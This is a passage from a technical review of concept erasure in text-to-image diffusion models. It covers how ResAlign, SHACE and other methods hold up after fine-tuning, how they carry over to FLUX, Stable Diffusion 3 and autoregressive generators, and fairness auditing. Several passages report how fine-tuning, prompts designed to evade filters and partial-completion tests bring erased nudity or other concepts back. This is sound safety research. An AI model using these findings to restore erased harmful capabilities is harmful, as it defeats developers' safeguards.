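ResAlign, from Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, prepares for further training by simulating it during the erasure. The method repeatedly trains a temporary copy of the model, checks how far the copy has regained the unwanted ability, and adjusts the original to reduce this. It minimises

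$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{R}(\theta) + \beta\,\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\bigr]$$

The first term is low when the model does badly on unsafe pictures, and the second keeps its other outputs close to the original model's. The third measures how much of the erasure is undone in the simulated fine-tuning, where θ_FT is the weights of the fine-tuned copy.

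The unedited model produced sexual content for 36.0% of the test prompts. ESD reduced this to 6.8% and ResAlign to 0.1%. After training on harmless pictures from DiffusionDB, a collection of generated images, the rate rose to 22.1% for ESD and 6.9% for ResAlign. ResAlign made image quality slightly worse, with an FID (lower is better) of 18.18, compared with 16.90 for the unedited model and 16.88 for ESD.

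The simulation accounts for most of the benefit. On a second harmless dataset, the full method ended at 1.9%, while a version without the simulation ended at 22.7%. That version resembles gradient ascent with an added preservation term. In the previous section's probes, gradient ascent looked closest to destroying a concept, so doing well on those probes doesn't guarantee that an erasure will survive further training. Varying the data in the simulation was especially important, since a fixed dataset left the rate at 18.3%.

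Li and colleagues suggest that ordinary erasure leaves the weights at a sharp point, where small changes can restore a lot of harmful ability, and that ResAlign finds a flatter one. Their mathematical argument assumes that further training changes the weights slightly and at random, but real training pushes them in particular directions.

### Keeping the erasure out of stable heads

The remedy in "Erased but Recoverable" is called SHACE (stable-head-aware concept erasure). An attention layer performs several lookups in parallel, each with its own slice of the matrices, and each of these is an attention head. The researchers adapted the unedited model to subjects such as cats and backpacks, and looked for heads whose outputs hardly changed. One of their measures compares the main directions of a head's output before training, U₀, with those at a later checkpoint, U_s:

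$$\mathrm{Sim} = \frac{\lVert U_0^\top U_s \rVert_F^2}{r}$$

With r directions in each set, the score is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. A second measure tracks whether the size of the output changes.

The researchers then examined models that had been trained further after an erasure. The 30 most stable heads had outputs closer to the unedited model's than other heads did. The researchers interpret this as stable heads drifting back towards their original behaviour, which would undo any erasure stored in them. But the comparison shows only the distances after the further training, so these heads may never have moved far.

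SHACE trains the model towards a target like ESD's, using both prompts and pictures of the concept, but keeps the 30 stable heads fixed, so the erasure has to happen in the other heads. Forget-Me-Not works on cross-attention, and Co-Erasing uses pictures as well as text. The table gives the rates (%) under ordinary prompts before and after DreamBooth training on the dog. The last column gives FID on ordinary captions for the models with guns erased.

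| Method | Gun | Nudity | Van Gogh's style | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 → 24 | 44 → 50 | 2 → 8 | 32.8 → 35.3 |
| UCE | 8 → 10 | 28 → 54 | 2 → 2 | 35.6 → 37.4 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26 → 30 | 52 → 83 | 32 → 40 | 34.5 → 36.5 |
| SPM | 22 → 24 | 44 → 58 | 42 → 50 | 33.4 → 36.0 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 → 14 | 2 → 30 | 2 → 8 | 35.9 → 34.3 |
| ResAlign | 4 → 8 | 12 → 14 | 8 → 10 | 33.5 → 35.8 |
| SHACE | 0 → 6 | 2 → 6 | 0 → 4 | 32.1 → 34.5 |

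SHACE ended with the lowest rates for guns and nudity, and its rates also stayed at or below 6% after LoRA and Custom Diffusion. In the table, its advantage over ResAlign comes from suppressing the concepts better at the start, since ResAlign's rates rose slightly less. But with BOFT and LoHa, two adaptation methods the researchers hadn't used to choose the stable heads, ResAlign's rate for guns rose by 10 and 8 points, while SHACE's rose by 4 each time. Small differences are unreliable here because the gun rates all move in steps of 2 points, as they would with 50 pictures, so 6% and 8% may be one picture apart.

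UCE's rate for nudity nearly doubled, but its rates for guns and Van Gogh stayed about the same. One likely reason is that an artist's name is a narrow target, while many different words can lead to nudity.

Keeping the heads fixed slightly reduced image quality. Before any further training, FID rose from 31.2 without fixed heads to 32.1 with 30 and 33.4 with 50. The comparison leaves out the unedited model, so it doesn't show how much the erasure reduced image quality overall. The edited model could still learn new subjects, and its pictures of the dog resembled the reference photographs about as closely as the unedited model's did.

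The same experiments cast doubt on the explanation. The rate for guns rose from 0 to 34% without fixed heads, but only from 2 to 4% with 30 random heads fixed, and from 0 to 4% with the 30 least stable heads fixed. Fixing some heads clearly helps, but if storing the erasure in stable heads were the problem, fixing the least stable ones should have worked badly.

Fixing the stable heads also made the erasure harder to get around when the researchers searched for prompts that would do so. After the dog training, these prompts succeeded 16% of the time with the stable heads fixed, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable heads. Most of that gap existed before the training, when the rates were 10%, 34% and 28%.

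### Training on the erased concept itself

"Safety Alignment Backfires" instead puts the safeguard in a separate LoRA. Whoever adapts the model removes this LoRA before further training and reattaches it afterwards, so the training can't weaken it. That could suit a company that adapts models for customers. It offers little protection when anyone can download the weights, because a user can leave the safeguard off.

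ResAlign and SHACE don't depend on the user's cooperation, but neither can guarantee that a concept stays erased if the new training pictures show it. When Li and colleagues mixed unsafe pictures into the training data, the rate of unsafe output rose for every method, though least for ResAlign. They consider perfect resistance difficult and perhaps impossible, because diffusion models easily learn new concepts from a few examples. If a concept returns after this kind of training, we can't tell much about what the edit left behind, since the model may have learned the concept again from the new pictures.

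## Do these methods and findings carry over to newer image generators?

Nearly all the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1, and researchers still test new erasure methods on these models, as in *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Newer generators differ in how the prompt influences the image, which text encoder they use and what the network predicts, and some don't generate images by removing noise. Each of these differences causes problems for different methods.

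### Text and image in the same attention layer

In the U-Net, the image looks up information from the text, but the text embeddings stay the same throughout. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use a transformer instead, which divides the latent into patches and treats each patch as an image token. As *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) explains, the attention layers in Stable Diffusion 3 combine the queries, keys and values of the text and image tokens:

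$$O = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_{\text{text}};\,Q_{\text{img}}]\,[K_{\text{text}};\,K_{\text{img}}]^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_{\text{text}};\,V_{\text{img}}]$$

The text tokens now attend to the image too, so the vector for "church" changes from layer to layer and depends on the partly denoised image. UCE computes its new matrices from one fixed embedding of "church", which exists only where the text enters the model. In deeper layers, the vector varies with the prompt, seed and step, so UCE's formula has no single input.

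FLUX.1 adds another difficulty because its later blocks use the same weights for text and image tokens, which its early blocks process separately before joint attention. Changing how the shared weights process "church" also changes any image patch with a similar vector. *Z-Erase* (2026) reports that ESD and EraseAnything, a method designed for FLUX, both made generation collapse in models built entirely from blocks with shared weights.

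Some findings from the U-Net still hold. In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that FLUX's attention maps still link words to parts of the picture. Setting a word's attention to zero removed its concept, although small changes in spelling could bring it back. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) reports that swapping the values for "cat" and "dog" in FLUX changed which animal appeared, while swapping the keys changed little. This matches the earlier rough rule that values determine what a word contributes.

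### Larger text encoders

FLUX takes its text tokens from T5, a language model trained on text alone. Stable Diffusion 3 combines tokens from T5 and two CLIP encoders. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) found that attention to CLIP's tokens was concentrated in specific regions, while attention to T5's was more spread out. Attention to T5's tokens for "blue sky", for example, sometimes extended to the ocean.

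Methods that edit the prompt's embedding are less effective in generators that use T5 as a text encoder. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) reports that prompts involving nudity form a tight cluster in CLIP's embedding space but spread in many directions in T5's. T5 also mixes a word's meaning into neighbouring tokens, so removing one direction or editing one token leaves much of the concept in place.

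Choosing substitutes and deciding which concepts to preserve also become harder. When Fan and colleagues searched T5's vocabulary for the words closest to "nude", the top three were "lean", "deer" and "girl". They had a language model choose the concepts to preserve instead.

### Flow matching and distilled models

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX learn by flow matching. During training, the latent lies on a straight line between the clean latent z₀ and pure noise ε, and the network predicts the velocity v, which points along that line:

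$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad v = \epsilon - z_0$$

The methods can still be used when a model estimates velocity v instead of noise ε, because a velocity estimate also provides a noise estimate through ε = z_t + (1 − t)v. The difference between two velocity estimates is the difference between the matching noise estimates divided by 1 − t, and this divisor is the same for every number in the latent. Semantic guidance would therefore select the same top 5% of numbers and, apart from its momentum term, push the picture in the same way. ESD also carries over easily, and Fan and colleagues use its loss with v in place of the noise estimate.

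Distillation is a bigger obstacle. Developers can use it to train a model that produces a good picture in a few steps. *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* (Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) notes that such models don't use classifier-free guidance, so they don't compute the unprompted estimate that semantic guidance subtracts. Someone could still get an estimate by running the model with an empty prompt, but the model's training may not have made it meaningful. A model that takes four steps also has no room for a ten-step warm-up.

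Starodubcev and colleagues take a different approach, editing images through the pooled embedding. In FLUX, this is a single vector that CLIP supplies for the whole prompt, and it helps to scale and shift the activations in every block. They change a person's hair by adding the difference between the vectors for two texts, such as "long hair" and "short hair". The method works in distilled models and adds almost no computation. Their tests concentrate on qualities such as aesthetics and the drawing of hands, so its value for balancing gender or race is still unknown.

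### Pictures made token by token

Autoregressive generators work more like language models. A tokenizer turns pictures into sequences of discrete tokens, and the model predicts each token from the prompt c and the tokens before it. *VCE* (2025) gives the usual formula:

$$p(q_1,\dots,q_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(q_t \mid q_{<t},\, c)$$

Autoregressive image generators have no noise estimate to steer. Some fill in the picture row by row, finishing one part before starting the next, so they have no rough version of the whole composition early on. Others, such as Infinity, begin with a coarse version of the whole picture and then add finer detail.

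ESD transfers badly to Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model. *EAR* (2025) reports that applying ESD to random patches damaged parts of the picture and erased the concept only weakly. *Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) proposes a method for visual autoregressive models, with one loss for erasure and another for preservation. *Obliviate* (2026) describes erasure in autoregressive models as much less explored than erasure in diffusion models.

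UCE's assumptions still hold in some of these models. Infinity, for example, takes fixed text embeddings through ordinary cross-attention, and in this respect it resembles Stable Diffusion 1.4 more than FLUX does.

### Editing the entrance for text

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) tested erasure on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev, and two sizes of Infinity, with about 2 and 8 billion parameters. Its method, BLOCK, edits the layer through which text enters the main network. All four models have a linear layer there, and the two diffusion models also have a small network that processes the pooled embedding.

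BLOCK replaces these layers with transcoders. A transcoder resembles the sparse autoencoder in SAeUron, but it learns to reproduce a layer's output instead of its input, so it can take the layer's place:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Only 32 features can be active at once. To erase "church", the method pairs each feature that is active for that word with one that is active for an empty token, then changes the first feature's output vector so that it contributes what the second would. Together, the edited features produce the output for an empty token. If a feature has an activation of 2 for "church" and its pair has an activation of 3 for the empty token, the feature's new output vector is 1.5 times its pair's, since 2 × 1.5 = 3.

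The tests used 20 objects and 10 styles, and LLaVA, a vision-language model, judged the pictures. LocoEdit is a closed-form method that edits only the layers that matter most. The table gives the results in percent. "Removed" means LLaVA didn't recognise the target, and the figures in the unedited rows are derived from its accuracy on the original models' pictures.

| Model | Method | Objects removed | Other objects kept | Styles removed | Other styles kept |
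|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 | Unedited | 5.7 | 94.3 | 37.9 | 62.1 |
| | LocoEdit | 37.9 | 85.8 | 41.5 | 59.2 |
| | UCE | 84.5 | 82.2 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| | BLOCK | 68.0 | 93.0 | 69.6 | 67.3 |
| FLUX | Unedited | 4.7 | 95.3 | 68.2 | 31.8 |
| | LocoEdit | 35.8 | 91.2 | 66.5 | 33.2 |
| | UCE | 87.5 | 82.3 | 67.4 | 34.8 |
| | BLOCK | 93.2 | 96.6 | 88.6 | 36.1 |
| Infinity-2B | Unedited | 4.4 | 95.6 | 61.2 | 38.8 |
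| | LocoEdit | 85.7 | 68.1 | 81.3 | 37.7 |
| | UCE | 72.5 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 35.1 |
| | BLOCK | 91.2 | 84.5 | 86.8 | 39.6 |
| Infinity-8B | Unedited | 3.6 | 96.4 | 36.8 | 63.2 |
| | LocoEdit | 88.7 | 70.5 | 80.1 | 59.6 |
| | UCE | 75.4 | 69.4 | 76.8 | 58.8 |
| | BLOCK | 90.2 | 95.7 | 85.4 | 63.7 |

BLOCK has the best overall balance, but UCE removed more objects from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The style scores are hard to interpret because LLaVA often fails to recognise a style even in unedited pictures. On FLUX, UCE and LocoEdit appear to remove about two-thirds of styles, but the unedited model would get the same score. Some edited models also scored higher than the unedited model at keeping other styles, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

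UCE removed more objects from the two joint-attention models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, than from Infinity, and did less damage to other objects. This is surprising because Infinity's cross-attention suits UCE better. Kumar and colleagues say they edited the matrices in all cross-attention layers of every model, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX have no separate cross-attention layers. They may have edited the matrices that receive text tokens instead. Either way, a method can still give useful results on a model that it doesn't suit in theory.

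On Stable Diffusion 3.5, BLOCK also beat six other methods, including SAeUron, EraseAnything and Adaptive Guided Erasure, which removed 58 to 65% of objects. UCE removed 84.5%, more than BLOCK or any of the six.

Erasing ten concepts in turn with BLOCK gives the same result as erasing them together. BLOCK works less well on concepts that were not in the transcoder's training. When that training included only five of the ten styles, BLOCK removed 71% of those styles and 53% of the others, compared with about 38% for the unedited model. Training takes 10 to 100 minutes per model, and each erasure then takes about a second.

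Kumar and colleagues call the removal permanent because the transcoder replaces part of the model and users can't simply detach it. But the layers that draw churches keep their original weights. BLOCK suppresses a concept where text enters the model, so a test that bypasses the text, such as partial completion, might still reveal it.

The classifiers also had trouble with the newer models. The benchmark's style classifier, built around Stable Diffusion 1.5, recognised only 2 to 6% of styles in the unedited models' pictures, although it still recognised over 90% of objects. LLaVA did better, recognising 32 to 63% of styles in the main tests, but its human check was limited. Two people agreed that 89 of 100 pictures showed the intended style, and LLaVA recognised the style in 84 of those. The checked pictures were probably unusually clear, since this rate is far higher than in the main tests.

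### Editing one text encoder out of two

HiRM (high-level representation misdirection) edits the text encoder itself. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, train only the first block of CLIP's encoder, but choose its new weights by their effect on the last block:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl\lVert h_t - c\,\hat r_t\bigr\rVert^2$$

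Here h_t is the last block's output for token t of a prompt that names the target, r̂_t is a random direction, and c sets the strength. Another version replaces the random direction with the output for a chosen substitute. In a test that erased nudity, using the first block's output instead of the last block's erased slightly more but cut the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 30.1 to 18.7.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version with a substitute erased 96.2% of objects and kept 97.8% of the others. In the partial completion test described earlier, when the original model ran the first five steps, the erased object returned in 9.4% of this version's pictures, compared with 42.7% for UCE and 32.5% for ESD-u.

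HiRM gets that result while leaving the U-Net unchanged, so the ability to draw a church from a half-finished picture must still be there. The altered embedding probably describes something else and steers the picture away from the church. A low score in partial completion therefore doesn't show that a concept is gone.

FLUX uses the same CLIP encoder, so Lee and colleagues could insert the edited copy without further training. They tested only the random version, and only on nudity. The table shows nudity detection rates in percent, first for a standard set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, then for prompts designed to get around safeguards.

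| Method on FLUX.1-dev | Standard prompts | Designed prompts | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 4.49 | 25.4 | 30.8 |
| UCE | 3.27 | 9.3 | 30.9 |
| ESD | 2.93 | 7.1 | 30.7 |
| EraseAnything | 2.64 | 6.6 | 30.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 1.83 | 3.2 | 30.2 |
| HiRM | 3.23 | 9.7 | 30.8 |
| ESD and HiRM | 2.51 | 3.3 | 30.6 |
| EraseAnything and HiRM | 1.57 | 2.5 | 30.5 |

HiRM's edit carries over to FLUX, but with much less effect. On the standard prompts, it cut nudity by 95% in Stable Diffusion 1.4 (from 17.80% to 0.96%) and by only 28% in FLUX.

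This is probably because T5, which Lee and colleagues left unedited, still passes the prompt's content to FLUX. Starodubcev and colleagues measured how much each encoder contributes in FLUX schnell, a distilled version. For prompts of ten tokens, the CLIP score fell from 30.1 to 29.0 without CLIP's vector and to 28.9 without T5, so either encoder could largely replace the other. For prompts of 77 tokens, removing CLIP's vector lowered the score only from 33.1 to 32.8. This suggests that HiRM would work worst on long prompts.

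In HiDream-Fast, another recent generator, removing CLIP's vector made no difference to quality, so editing CLIP should have almost no effect there. Some newer models have dropped the vector. HiRM may have left the CLIP score unchanged on FLUX because the CLIP encoder contributes little there too, so editing it can't do much harm.

Kumar and colleagues ran into the same problem in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, where they had to edit the model both where the pooled embedding enters and where the text tokens enter. Combining methods that act in different places also helps, as the last two rows of the table show.

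Two tests of UCE on FLUX gave very different results. Lee and colleagues found that it cut nudity by 27% on their standard prompts, while Kumar and colleagues found that it cut detections of exposed body parts by 71%, from 605 to 173. The two teams counted differently, and they may also have adapted UCE to FLUX differently.

### Fairness in newer models

Newer models still have strong gender biases. In Gupta and Brown's audit, the overall share of men was somewhat lower for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium than for version 1.5, but much of the skew cancels out in that average because some occupations are drawn mostly as women and others mostly as men. Fu and colleagues scored Stable Diffusion 3 one occupation at a time and found a far more lopsided split.

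Several fairness methods can't be applied directly to newer transformer-based image generators. Interpret Diffusion, DiffLens and the adapter in "Debias Anything" all use the U-Net's bottleneck, which these models lack. EFA adds its correction to cross-attention layers.

To find a new place to intervene, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairFlow*, ran FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 on pairs of prompts with the same seed. They copied one layer's output from the second run into the first and measured how close the resulting image was to the second run's image. A few layers had most of the effect. FairFlow learns a direction for each attribute and adds it at those layers during part of the generation. Chen and colleagues report that this reduces gender and racial bias, separately and in combination, with almost no extra computation.

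They also argue that the image side of the model adds bias of its own, which would limit how much correcting the prompt or its embedding can help. Their comparison with Fair Diffusion is harder to interpret because they describe it as a method that only changes prompts, so they may not have tested it with semantic guidance.

### What can outsiders learn about closed systems?

Anyone with access to a commercial image service can count who appears in its pictures. With 1,000 pictures of firefighters, the margin of error for the share of women is about 3 percentage points, not counting labelling mistakes. They can also check whether the service produces a named style or character on request and, as Wan and colleagues did with DALL-E 3, whether asking for diversity makes historical scenes less accurate.

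Outsiders usually can't find out why an image service produces the pictures it does. A gender-balanced set of firefighters could come from a balanced model, from steering, or from a program that adds "female" to half the prompts. If a service never draws in a particular artist's style, its developers may have erased the style from the model, or a filter may block the artist's name or reject the finished pictures. Outsiders can't run the tests for surviving concepts, which need the model's weights or its half-finished pictures. Repeating an audit may not help either, because the company can change the model or the way it rewrites prompts without telling anyone.

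These audits measure what users get, which matters most for fairness, but they are much weaker evidence about the underlying model. Even when Google explained Gemini's public failure, it did not describe how it had tuned the feature. If companies returned the rewritten prompt and the model version with each picture, auditors could at least separate the effect of rewriting from the model's own associations.
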